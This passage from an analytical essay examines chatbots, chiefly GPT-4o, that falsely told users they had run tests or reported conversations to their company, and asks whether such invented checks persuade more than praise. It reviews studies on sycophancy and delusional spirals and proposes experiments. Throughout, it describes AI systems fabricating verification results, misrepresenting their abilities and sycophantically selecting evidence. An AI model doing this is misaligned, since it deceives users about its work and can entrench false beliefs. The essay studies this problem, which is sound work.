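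To apply this to false reports of checks, a researcher would record activations during true reports of real runs, honest mistakes and lies told on instruction. The researcher could train a simple classifier on these and apply it to reports that a model invented unprompted. The training examples would also need to include fiction, because a false statement made while playing a role might look different from both a lie and a mistake, and the classifier could otherwise confuse improvisation with deceit. Even a clean result would show only that the model had the information. The model could have learned to ignore it from its initial training on text or from rewards.

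### The problem of GPT-4o

Most of the strongest evidence that chatbots knowingly make false reports comes from reasoning models, but Brooks and Irwin were talking to GPT-4o. Deliberative alignment can't explain GPT-4o's behaviour if, as Halstead and Westover describe, OpenAI used it on the o-series. The rates Williams and colleagues measured come only from reasoning models, and in Transluce's tests the GPT models falsely claimed to have run code less often than the reasoning models did. The findings on reasoning models are therefore evidence of a related failure, but they don't establish what caused the false reports in the breakthrough-belief cases.

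GPT-4o was trained with human ratings, and there is some evidence that later training changed how earlier GPT models expressed confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, a predecessor that was also not a reasoning model. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4's confidence in its multiple-choice answers closely matched how often they were right, but the match was worse afterwards. These measurements concern exam questions, but they show that a model's confidence can become less accurate during the stage of training to which this view attributes false reports.

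The dates don't fit well with blaming the update that added users' thumbs-up clicks to GPT-4o's training. OpenAI withdrew it about a week before Brooks first asked about pi. Irwin had begun discussing physics in April and may have used the updated model for a few days, but the chatbot's quoted claim to have tested his paper from every angle is undated. If rewards were responsible in these cases, they were more likely the ones already used to train GPT-4o before the update.

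MASK is the best evidence that GPT-4o could say things that contradicted its own beliefs. In its tests, GPT-4o lied about as often as o3-mini, so a model doesn't need a chain of thought to lie. But this doesn't show whether GPT-4o was lying to Brooks or only continuing a story.

OpenAI could learn more by comparing GPT-4o with the version from before any training on human ratings. It could give both versions the same excerpts from Brooks's conversation, each ending just before ChatGPT claimed that a test had succeeded or that it had filed a report, and have them continue each excerpt several hundred times. If the earlier version made such claims as often as the finished one, learning from text would be enough to explain them. If the claims became much more common after training on ratings, that would directly support the training account in GPT-4o itself. The experiment would require a saved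 copy of each version, which only OpenAI could have, and the transcripts that Brooks offered to its support team in 2025.

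## The view that a false check persuades more than praise

Whatever causes false verification reports, they do the most harm if they change what users believe. ChatGPT constantly praised Brooks and Irwin, but on one view its supposed tests did more to convince them. The opposite view is that the praise convinced them and the talk of testing made little difference.

Most people know how to discount praise. A user who is told that their theory is brilliant can remember that chatbots call everything brilliant. Praise is also an opinion, so nobody can prove it false. But a statement that 10,000 simulations matched the user's formula 98.7% of the time looks like a fact. To dismiss it, the user has to suppose that the chatbot made up the simulations, which is a much stranger thing to suspect than flattery.

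A report of a successful test may also work best on the people who are hardest to flatter. Someone who distrusts compliments will want to know whether anyone has checked the theory, and the report answers that question when more compliments would not.

Doubt then makes matters worse. An honest test might fail and count against the user's theory. But if a chatbot reports success every time, a user who keeps asking for proof, as Brooks did, gets more apparent evidence with each request, so the most doubtful users end up with the most of it.

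### The arithmetic of praise and tests

Suppose a user starts out thinking there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their discovery is real. Among 100,000 such users, 100 have discovered something and 99,900 have not. If the chatbot praises 95% of the real discoveries and 90% of the false ones, it praises 95 users who are right and 89,910 who are wrong. A user who receives praise then has a 95 in 90,005 chance of being right, or about 0.11%, which is barely higher than the original 0.1% because the chatbot praises nearly everyone.

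Suppose the chatbot reports a successful test, and the user believes such a test passes 95% of real discoveries and only 5% of false ones. A test that accurate would pass 95 users who are right and 4,995 who are wrong, so a user whose theory passes would have about a 1.9% chance of being right.

The two differ in their likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The ratio is 95 divided by 90, or about 1.06, for the praise and 95 divided by 5, or 19, for the test. To combine several pieces of evidence, the user multiplies the starting odds by each ratio. The odds start at 1 to 999, and multiplying them by 19 for each of three tests gives odds of 6,859 to 999, or a probability of about 87%.

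The table compares this user's confidence with the confidence the same reports would justify if the chatbot reported success for 95% of real discoveries and 90% of false ones.

| Successful tests reported | What the user concludes | What the reports justify |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 2 | 27% | 0.11% |
| 3 | 87% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 99% | 0.12% |

With these numbers, it would take about 54 compliments to persuade the user as much as one test, even if each counted as separate evidence.

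After a single test, the user's confidence is still only 1.9%, so convincing the user takes repeated tests. The multiplication is valid only if the tests are independent, meaning that a false theory that has passed one test is no more likely than other false theories to pass the next. Three runs of the same program on the same data amount to roughly one test. ChatGPT moved Brooks from packing problems to cryptography and then to radio signals, and successes in such different fields would look more independent than repeated runs of one program.

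The user's starting estimate matters just as much. A user who already thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance of having made a discovery needs only one test to reach 50%. Praise could plausibly raise the starting estimate by persuading users that they are the sort of person who makes discoveries, and the praise and the tests would then strengthen each other.

### The mistake about the source

The user who arrives at 87% has done the arithmetic correctly but should not have used 5%, which is how often a real test would pass a false theory. The user has only a report of a test, so the calculation should use how often this chatbot reports success when the theory is false. If that figure is 90%, the reports are no stronger evidence than the praise was.

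The 5% is an understandable guess, because it would be about right for a human colleague. People lose nothing by exaggerating a compliment, but they seldom invent an experiment because they may lose their career for it, a penalty that a chatbot doesn't face.

A little suspicion would have protected a user who reasoned this way. Suppose the user allows a 10% chance that the chatbot always reports success, whatever the truth, and a 90% chance that it honestly reports tests like the ones above. After three successes, the probability that the discovery is real is about 0.9%, and further successes never raise it above 1%. This is because a long run of successes is at least as likely from a chatbot that always reports success as from honest tests of a real discovery. The same three successes should make the user about 99% sure that the chatbot always reports success. Even if the initial suspicion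 was only 1%, confidence in the discovery would stay below 8%.

So if three reports nearly convince a user who started at 1 in 1,000, that user must either have almost ruled out that the chatbot was making the reports up or never have considered it.

Praise is easy to discount only for users who know that chatbots flatter people. A user who thinks of ChatGPT as an expert mathematician could take the word "breakthrough" as an expert's verdict and give it as high a likelihood ratio as a test result. The argument therefore fits users who have heard about flattery but not about invented tests.

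### Adler's doubts about the escalation reports

Even people who know the product well can misjudge what a chatbot can do. When Adler read ChatGPT's false escalation reports, he had to ask OpenAI whether they could be true. He told Nolan that he knew how the system worked but doubted his own knowledge because the claims were "so convincing and so adamant". He said the experience made him sympathetic to users who know less about these systems and feel led astray.

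Adler's reaction is good evidence that the reports were plausible. It is weaker evidence about false tests, because a false escalation report is much easier to believe. A new way of reporting conversations is an ordinary product feature, and nobody would put the odds of one at 1 in 1,000. A user might start out thinking it 20% likely that a chatbot can file reports. If they judge a detailed, insistent claim to be four times as likely from a chatbot that can as from one that can't, the claim raises that probability to 50%.

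Adler settled the question by asking people who could look it up, but Brooks had no former colleagues at OpenAI to ask. More questions to ChatGPT would not have helped him. Wilkins explains in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* that ChatGPT had no access to the system that flags conversations for the company, so it could not have known about a flag even if there had been one.

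### An ideal reasoner and a sycophantic chatbot

The worked example depends on numbers chosen to make a point. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a fuller model of a user who always updates correctly but may misunderstand the chatbot. The user wants to settle a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts at 50%. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

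1. The user voices an opinion at random, in proportion to current belief. A user who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous voices that opinion 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two pieces of evidence, such as that day's news stories. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one piece of evidence. If the reply is impartial, it picks one at random and reports it accurately. If the reply is sycophantic, it makes whichever claim would most strengthen the opinion the user has just voiced, whether or not the claim is true.
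4. The user updates, assuming that the reply was impartial.

Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from none to all and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic delusional spiral if the user ever became 99% sure of the false answer. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, so the user must see 12 more pieces for the false answer than against it to become that sure.

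Spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. They were significantly more common when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, and when all replies were, half of the users became convinced of the false answer. A fully sycophantic chatbot passes on nothing from the outside world and reinforces whichever opinion the user happens to voice first. The researchers cite an estimate that leading models are sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time.

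Another simulated chatbot made up evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It also misled some users, but fewer at every level, because random false evidence partly cancels out instead of always supporting the user's opinion.

The sycophantic chatbot in this model only selects or invents evidence, as a chatbot does when it makes up a successful test. The model shows that such evidence can by itself convince a faultless reasoner of something false. Because the model doesn't include flattery, it can't show that evidence persuades more than flattery does.

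Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. One limited the chatbot to saying true things, though it could still choose which. Spirals became less common, but even at 10% sycophancy they were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. A chatbot could mislead a user in the same way by running ten real tests of a theory and mentioning only the one that succeeded.

The other remedy, which helped much more, was to give the user a correct understanding of how a sycophantic chatbot behaves, so that the user only had to work out what share of its replies were sycophantic. Spirals still occurred significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, spirals became rarer because the constant agreement revealed that the chatbot was sycophantic. Users facing a very sycophantic chatbot mostly learned to ignore it, and their belief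 stayed near 50%.

With both remedies in place, spirals were rarer than when an uninformed user talked to the same truthful chatbot. But the truthful chatbot misled the informed user more often than the chatbot that made things up did. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selected truths are harder to detect statistically than inventions. They compare this to a result in economics, in which a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate even when the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy.

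If this carries over to real conversations, stopping chatbots from inventing tests would reduce the danger but not remove it, because they could still run tests that show nothing.

The model assumes that users start out 50% confident, which limits how far it applies to breakthroughs. A user who began by giving the discovery a 1 in 1,000 chance would voice belief in it in only about one round in 1,000. In the other rounds, a sycophantic chatbot would agree that there was no discovery. The model therefore describes someone who is already torn. Brooks kept presenting his theory even when he doubted it, which gave ChatGPT something to agree with every time. A user who did that from a starting point of 1 in 1,000 would need a surplus of 29 pieces of evidence instead of 12, which could still easily build up over thousands of messages.

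### Evidence that fits whatever the user believes

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) studied evidence that is true but could never have counted against the user. They prove that if a chatbot generates examples from the user's own hypothesis, and the user takes them for independent evidence, a population of such users gets no closer to the truth on average. Each user still grows increasingly confident in the hypothesis they started with, and a test that the hypothesis could not have failed has the same effect.

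They then tried it on 557 people, using a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. Many people guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. Over three rounds, each participant gave a guess and said how confident they were in it, and a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 supplied another sequence that fitted the rule.

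Some participants got sequences that fitted both the rule and their own guess, such as 8, 10, 12. Their confidence rose by an average of 9.5 points out of 100, though only 8.4% found the rule. Others got sequences that fitted the rule but not their guess, such as 2, 8, 14, and their confidence fell by 20.6 points. Among participants given random even numbers, confidence fell by 56.8 points and 29.5% found the rule. The chatbot with no instructions about which sequences to choose had much the same effect as the one told to confirm guesses. Confidence rose by 5.4 points, and 5.9% of participants found the rule.

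Another group used a chatbot instructed to praise their thinking enthusiastically. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, and their confidence rose no more than that of people who got confirming sequences. This slightly favours the view that evidence matters more than praise. But the praising chatbot also chose its own sequences, so its users received both praise and evidence. The task took about five minutes and had little at stake, unlike a theory someone has worked on for weeks.

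### Citations that nobody checks

A citation, like a reported test, suggests that something outside the conversation supports the answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some saw answers with no citations, and others saw answers with one or five. For some of those who saw citations, the links were taken at random from other people's questions.

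Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After allowing for differences between participants, a relevant citation added about 0.39 points. A random citation, which linked to an unrelated page, added about 0.13 points, roughly a third as much.

People could see where a link led by moving the mouse over it, but they did so for fewer than 10% of the answers that had one. When they checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than an answer with no citation, but their trust in the chatbot's later answers did not fall. This suggests that catching one false report may not make users wary of the next, though the finding rests on only 193 checked answers.

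*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) describes a larger experiment, with 4,927 Americans, in which invalid links increased trust as much as valid ones. People also trusted answers less when coloured highlighting showed how certain the model was, even when some of the highlighting marked high certainty. A chatbot that says which parts of its work it has not checked may therefore seem less trustworthy than one that invents a check.

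These effects are small. A rise of less than half a point in trust falls far short of a belief that one has made a revolutionary discovery in mathematics. Some experiments have also found that sources make people more careful. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while citations were associated with less reliance on wrong ones. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) also reports that people relied more on a model's answers when given its explanations than when given only the source document. Showing them relevant passages from the document reduced their reliance.

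The important difference may be whether the extra material makes the answer easier to check. People can compare a source passage with the answer, while an explanation from the model only gives them more of the model's text. A false verification report is more like the explanation, because it gives the user a result without a way to confirm it.

### The number of factual claims

Experiments on political persuasion offer more direct evidence that factual statements persuade people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with 19 language models instructed to change their minds. Of the eight sets of instructions tested, the most effective was to concentrate on facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for a plain instruction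 to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to moral values did worse than the plain instruction.

Across the instructions, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also more persuasive and less accurate than the August 2024 version. ChatGPT was probably running a model close to the March version when Brooks began asking about pi.

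However, when the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use made-up information, it made slightly more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. False claims seem to persuade about as well as true ones. The danger is that a model can invent a claim when it has no true one to make, for example by saying it tested a theory that is too vague to test.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later compared AI with skilled human persuaders, including world champion debaters, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They found that the AI won by giving more information, about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When they limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

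Participants were barely more likely to feel that a persuader had lied or made things up when more of the persuader's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). They also felt that they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

These conversations lasted only minutes and concerned opinions on public policy. In the later study, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months afterwards. But people in long chatbot conversations may receive new claims every day. The correlation between the density of claims and persuasion also comes from comparing whole conversations, so it doesn't show how much a single claim such as "the simulation matched" adds.

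### Learning that an adviser is wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether users notice over time that a chatbot's assurances are worthless. Participants answered questions about physics, logic and probability that had definite answers, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that argued for a particular answer. In the earlier discussions, the chatbot had always argued for the right answer with some participants and the wrong answer with others.

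When participants saw the correct answer after each discussion, they learned which chatbot to trust, following the reliable one 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the unreliable chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%.

When a user believes they have made a breakthrough, there is no known answer to check it against. A researcher would normally run a test, because the result doesn't depend on what anyone hopes. If a chatbot makes up the test, the user receives what looks like outside feedback, but it comes from the chatbot, whose reliability is in question. The user may then grow more confident in both the theory and the chatbot, because the chatbot keeps reporting that its predictions came true.

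Not everyone seeks such feedback. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people's decisions to check a chatbot's answers depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots, and little on the answers. Some checked regardless, and others hardly ever did. A false test is less necessary to convince a user who never asks for proof, so the argument applies best to people like Brooks, who kept asking.

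Jones and colleagues also found evidence for the opposite view. Of the persuaders' strategies, flattery was the one most strongly associated with success. This is only a correlation, and the persuaders also gave reasons for their answers, so flattery may have worked by making people more receptive to those reasons. But it is still some evidence against the idea that users simply discount praise.

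None of these experiments compares praise with a chatbot's claim to have run a test. A researcher could give people a plausible but false theory and have a chatbot respond to each person with a neutral summary, praise, an invented test result, or both praise and the result. Participants would estimate how likely the theory was to be true before and after the response, and could then ask the chatbot as many questions as they liked. If a false check persuades more than praise, the invented result should raise these estimates more, and the difference should be largest among people who ask for proof.

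## The view that praise, attachment and long conversations matter more

A chatbot's report of a test can convince only a user who trusts the chatbot. On the rival view, praise and companionship build that trust, and a user who has it will accept almost any claim. ChatGPT was praising Brooks before it mentioned any tests. The relationship might have convinced him even without the simulations.

A program could not test many of the false beliefs that people form with chatbots. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 accounts of harm, about half from users and the rest from partners, relatives and others, and identifies delusions in 102. The most common theme, found in 47 cases, was that the AI was conscious. Only 16 cases involved a scientific or pseudoscientific discovery. A chatbot can persuade someone that it is conscious without claiming to have run any tests,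 so delusions don't always depend on false verification reports. Those reports could still matter a great deal in the 16 cases where there was something to test. Chandra and colleagues also found that chatbots could mislead simulated users with carefully chosen truths, without inventing evidence.

### The chat logs of 19 users

The most detailed evidence comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), the study that Stanford HAI described. The logs come from 19 users and contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Many of the users came from the Human Line, and Brooks helped the researchers find participants. All 19 users said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, so the logs can't show what happens to typical users.

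The researchers wrote 28 codes, each describing one kind of message, such as a chatbot claiming to have feelings or a user expressing isolation. A language model read each message along with the three before it and scored how well it matched each code. The researchers also summarised what had happened to each user. Nine had developed pseudoscientific theories. One believed they had invented faster-than-light travel, and another believed they had discovered a new branch of mathematics. A third believed they had found a way to see into the future and decided to notify space agencies.

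On average, 65% of the chatbot's messages to a user contained positive affirmation, such as praise or encouragement. In 37.5%, it gave the user or their ideas grand significance, for instance by calling them historic. It misrepresented its own abilities in 36.7% of messages, and did so in every user's logs.

One of the study's examples shows how encouragement can keep a user hopeful about a theory after a failed test. A first run had not produced a factor, and the chatbot told the user that this didn't make the idea wrong, because they were still in "Phase 1 of physical verification". If the run was real, the chatbot reported its failure honestly and kept the user's hopes up without having to invent a success.

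### Why the figure for misrepresented ability is weak

The code behind the 36.7% covers much more than false verification reports, so the figure doesn't show that such reports were nearly as common as grand praise. The code includes any claim to an ability the chatbot lacks, promises it can't keep, unjustified certainty about things nobody could verify, and claims of bodily presence. The example given with the definition comes from a sexual scene in which the chatbot describes the user climbing on top of it. In another message the language model flagged, the chatbot tells the user, "I feel your feet on the Earth."

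The code may also miss some false claims of verification, because its definition excludes actions the chatbot can perform, such as searching the internet. It might therefore not count a false claim to have run a simulation in Python, though it should count a false claim to have alerted OpenAI.

The labels are unreliable too. For each code, three people judged 20 messages, ten that the language model had flagged and ten chosen at random. In the sample for misrepresented ability, the model had flagged 14 of the 20, and at least two of the three raters agreed with only 5 of those flags. If the same share held across all the logs, the true rate would be 36.7% × 5/14, or about 13%. With only 14 flagged messages, the confirmed share could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 61%, which would put the rate between about 6% and 22%. The raters found no missed cases among the six unflagged messages, but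 six are too few to rule out missed cases in the rest of the logs.

The paper's text and tables also give different figures for how much the raters agreed, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement between the language model and the human majority is 0.08 in the text and 0.25 in the table. Agreement among the people is 0.45 in the text and 0.38 in the table. The table is probably right about the language model, because the counts of correct and incorrect labels work out at 0.25, but the model's agreement with the human majority is poor on either figure.

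The same rough correction can be applied to other codes. It assumes that the language model missed nothing, and each result is based on a sample of 20 messages.

| What the chatbot did | Reported share of its messages | Flagged messages that people confirmed | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmed or encouraged the user | 65% | 15 of 18 | 54% |
| Ascribed grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 | 12% |
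| Misrepresented its abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 | 13% |
| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21% | 13 of 14 | 20% |
| Expressed romantic interest | 9% | 11 of 12 | 8% |

The correction also weakens the case for praise, because it lowers the figure for grand significance even more than the figure for ability. Ordinary encouragement still appears in about half of all messages, but how often a chatbot does something is a poor guide to how much it persuades. The chatbot encouraged Brooks constantly, yet telling him once that he had cracked 1024-bit keys could have persuaded him more than many compliments did.

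Nobody has counted false verification reports separately, although some of these logs may contain enough information to count them. Ten of the 19 users supplied at least part of their history in a format that can include entries for tool calls. Researchers could find each message in which the chatbot claimed to have run something and look for a matching entry. This method would miss empty tests and false claims to have read through a proof.

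### Romance and the length of conversations

Moore and colleagues also looked at which kinds of messages tended to be followed by longer stretches of conversation. They compared messages with and without a given code at the same relative position in a conversation, such as halfway through. Romantic interest from either the user or the chatbot predicted more than twice as many remaining messages.

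This comparison can't show whether closeness keeps people talking or long conversations lead to closeness. A message halfway through a conversation of 1,000 messages has 500 after it just because the conversation is long. If long conversations tend to turn romantic, the same result would appear even if romance did nothing to prolong them. It would also appear if the users who like romance also like long chats. The researchers note that these topics might be either a cause or a result of heavy use.

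Longer conversations also followed messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its abilities, claimed to be sentient or spoke of grand significance. The results on length therefore don't show that praise matters more than false claims. Conversation length also doesn't measure belief, since someone might keep chatting because they enjoy it.

Romance is an especially doubtful explanation for cases in which users believe they have made a breakthrough. Moore and colleagues noticed that some users who thought their chatbot was sentient formed romantic relationships with it, while others treated it as a friend with whom they were discovering fantastical technologies. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, delusional statements by the user were less than half as likely as usual. Users with a theory probably relate to the chatbot more as a colleague. One user thanked the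 chatbot for being "the best mental lab partner", and ChatGPT had similarly offered to work with Brooks "almost like lab partners". That kind of closeness depends partly on the chatbot seeming to do its share of the work, and it can give that impression by reporting a test.

*DelusionEval*, by Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), gives better evidence about length. The researchers took 589 excerpts from 18 of the users' conversations and had newer models write the chatbot's next reply to each. The excerpts were up to 20 messages long, but in some tests the researchers added earlier messages from the same conversation. For GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, 100 extra messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and the rate of affectionate or romantic ones by about 6, after adjusting for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way in the earlier messages.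 The extra messages had no clear effect on sycophancy.

A long history can therefore make a model's replies worse without making them more flattering. Misrepresenting abilities is one of the four behaviours in the delusional category, so long conversations might do harm partly by leading models to make more false claims. But the users' messages were the same in every replay, so the result doesn't show what anyone came to believe.

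### How chatbots sustain false beliefs

Flattery might also have less effect than it seems to if users would have become deluded anyway and the chatbot only echoed them. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used logs from 19 users to estimate who was influencing whom. A language model had labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

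The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades. An effect that starts at β shrinks to β × e^(−λt) after t more turns, so a larger λ means faster fading. When several delusional messages come close together, their effects add up. The total is in log-odds, so an effect of 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7.

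| Influence | Starting strength (β) | Turns until it halves | Average effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.5 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 3.0 |

A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot, but most of the effect faded within a turn or two. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. A version of the statistical model without influence from chatbot to user fitted the logs significantly worse, which counts against the idea that the chatbots were only echoing people.

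The largest average effect was that of the chatbot's earlier replies on its later ones. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so. Mehta and colleagues treat sycophancy as influence in both directions between user and chatbot, and they conclude that the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies mattered substantially more. This supports the rival view's claim about long conversations more than its claim about flattery. It also fits how ChatGPT kept citing supposed tests to Brooks long after first reporting them.

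The analysis has a weakness that more messages wouldn't fix. A conversation that stays on one delusional topic for an hour will contain a cluster of delusional messages even if neither side is influencing the other. About a third of the labels that marked a user's message as delusional were also wrong. The labels record only that a message endorsed a delusion, so "you are a genius" and "the simulation confirmed it" could count the same.

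### Whether people discount praise

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that people often fail to recognise flattery and allow for it. The argument that false checks persuade more than praise assumes that they do. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict in which others had judged them to be in the wrong, such as a dispute with family, and read an AI's reply. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. In both, the AI either took the person's side or told them they were in the wrong.

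People whose AI took their side were more convinced that they were right, by about 2 points on a 7-point scale in the imagined conflicts and 1 point in the real ones. They were less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the replies more highly, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. Yet they described it as objective, fair or unbiased about as often as the other group. The effect held across differences in personality, attitudes towards AI and experience with it.

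If people mistake agreement for an impartial judgement, praise can partly take the place of a test. But the agreeable replies in these experiments were more than compliments. They were judgements of what someone had done, often with reasons. The experiments also had no neutral group. In the live conversations, Cheng and colleagues instructed the opposing chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so some of the difference between the groups may be because criticism made people less sure of themselves.

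One result counts against the importance of closeness. In the imagined conflicts, whether replies were warm and casual or more machine-like made no difference to how right people thought they were. However, a single friendly reply is very different from weeks of companionship. A quarrel with a relative also differs greatly from a theory of numbers, because a user can ask for a test of the theory but nobody can look up who was right in the quarrel.

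### What users say convinced them

Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, interviewed nine people who had recovered from such beliefs, for 60 to 90 minutes each. Their experiences had involved topics including quantum physics, cryptography and mathematics.

The published quotations are mostly about feeling important. One person said the chatbot was "planting seeds of grandiosity, uniqueness, and how I'm special". Another said it played on what people strive for most, "discovery and visibility and validation". A third described a shortcut to being remembered. No one mentions a simulation, a proof or any other check in these quotations.

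This is the most direct support for the rival view, but it is weak. The quotations come from a one-page poster and a short summary, and interviewees may have discussed tests in passages the researchers didn't quote. People also have limited insight into what changed their minds. After months of reading about sycophantic chatbots, someone might well remember the flattery and forget a table of invented results.

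*AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, which summarizes the same interviews, also reports that people often developed technical projects or expansive theories with the chatbot, and that the chatbot's strong validation sometimes made it an "intellectual authority". People trust an authority's praise because they assume the authority has examined the work. Brooks, by contrast, had cited the tests to Gemini, but he was still defending his theory at the time, while the people interviewed were looking back on beliefs they had given up.

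### Where the two views disagree

The two views are partly compatible. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), named after a delusion shared by two people, describes chatbots' validation as seeming objective while coming from a "knowledgeable and empathetic companion". The validation could seem objective because the chatbot falsely claims to have tested the discovery, and users could come to see the chatbot as a companion after weeks of friendly conversation.

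The two views differ on users who distrust flattery. If a reported test persuades on its own, it should convince these users even though compliments don't. If its effect depends on trust built through praise and closeness, users who have resisted both should dismiss the test as more flattery. The existing cases can't settle this because the users received praise and reported tests together. Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, which suggests that he distrusted what he was hearing, but he also paid for a subscription and kept talking, which suggests that his distrust was limited.

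Newer models may eventually help test this view. When Moore, Mock and colleagues replayed their excerpts, GPT-4o misrepresented its abilities in 36.9% of replies and GPT-5.4 in 5.1%. Positive affirmation fell much less, from 88.6% to 61.7%. If breakthrough-belief cases became rare among users of models that still praise people but seldom claim false abilities, that would count against this view. The evidence would be weak, because grand praise also fell, from 45.1% to 6.7%, and GPT-5.4 almost stopped endorsing delusions. The ability figures also rely on the same loose definition as the original study.

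### An experiment that could separate them

The experiment suggested earlier, which independently varies praise and claims of testing, would be a better test. Mehta and colleagues point out that provoking delusional episodes like those in their logs would be unethical, so the experiment would have to use beliefs that don't matter outside it.

Researchers could show participants cards with 16 imaginary beetles of different sizes, colours and patterns, tell them which half glow in the dark, and ask them to propose a rule for which ones glow. The researchers would have chosen the glowing beetles at random. With so few beetles and so many features, most people will find a rule that seems to fit, but no rule can predict the next beetle better than guessing. The rule would be the participant's own idea, like the theories in the real cases, and believing it for ten minutes would not affect their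 life.

Each participant would say how likely the rule was to work, then receive one of four scripted replies from a chatbot.

| | No claimed test | Claimed test |
|---|---|---|
| **No praise** | Restates the rule and describes the beetles on the cards | Says that the rule was right for 183 of 200 other beetles |
| **Praise** | Calls the rule brilliant and the participant unusually perceptive | Gives both the praise and the result |

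All four replies should be equally long and contain the same number of factual statements. Otherwise the claimed test might seem persuasive only because it added information, which Hackenburg and colleagues found to be persuasive in political conversations.

Participants would then give a new estimate and decide how much of a £2 bonus to bet on the rule, so that they would lose money if they were wrong. Before the bet became final, they could pay 20p to have a person check the rule against an answer key, which would measure their willingness to seek an outside check. A false claim to have tested the rule could reduce that willingness even if it barely changed their estimates, because people might feel that someone had already checked it. In real life, that could be the more dangerous effect, since an outside check could end the belief.

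The researchers could identify people who distrust flattery in a separate session a week earlier. Participants would rate some strangers' poems, read a chatbot's glowing reviews and rate the poems again. Those whose ratings hardly changed would count as distrustful. This would be better than asking people whether they fall for flattery, because most would probably say no.

If praise raised the distrustful group's estimates by 1 point out of 100 and the claimed test raised them by 15, that would support the view that false checks persuade people whom praise does not. If the claimed test also raised the distrustful group's estimates by only 1 point, but everyone else's by 15, the rival view would look much stronger. If the claimed test worked only when praise came with it, each would depend on the other.

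Comparing distrustful and trusting people would need a large sample. If estimates typically varied by about 25 points from person to person, around 800 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect of the claimed test. Detecting a 5-point difference in that effect between equal-sized groups of distrustful and trusting people would take about 3,100.

The researchers could study closeness by having half the participants chat with the chatbot about everyday subjects for 15 minutes a day in the week before the experiment. The rest would use it for the first time during the experiment. If attachment matters, the first group should be more convinced by the same claim to have run a test.

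The experiment would still deceive people, so it would need ethics board approval and a full explanation afterwards. Cheng and colleagues told every participant in their live study that the experimenters had assigned the chatbot's opinion. Here, the researchers should also show participants how they chose the beetles at random, explain that no test took place, and pay everyone the full bonus. They should exclude people with a history of psychosis or mania, and contact participants a week later to make sure nobody still believed the rule or felt distressed about it.

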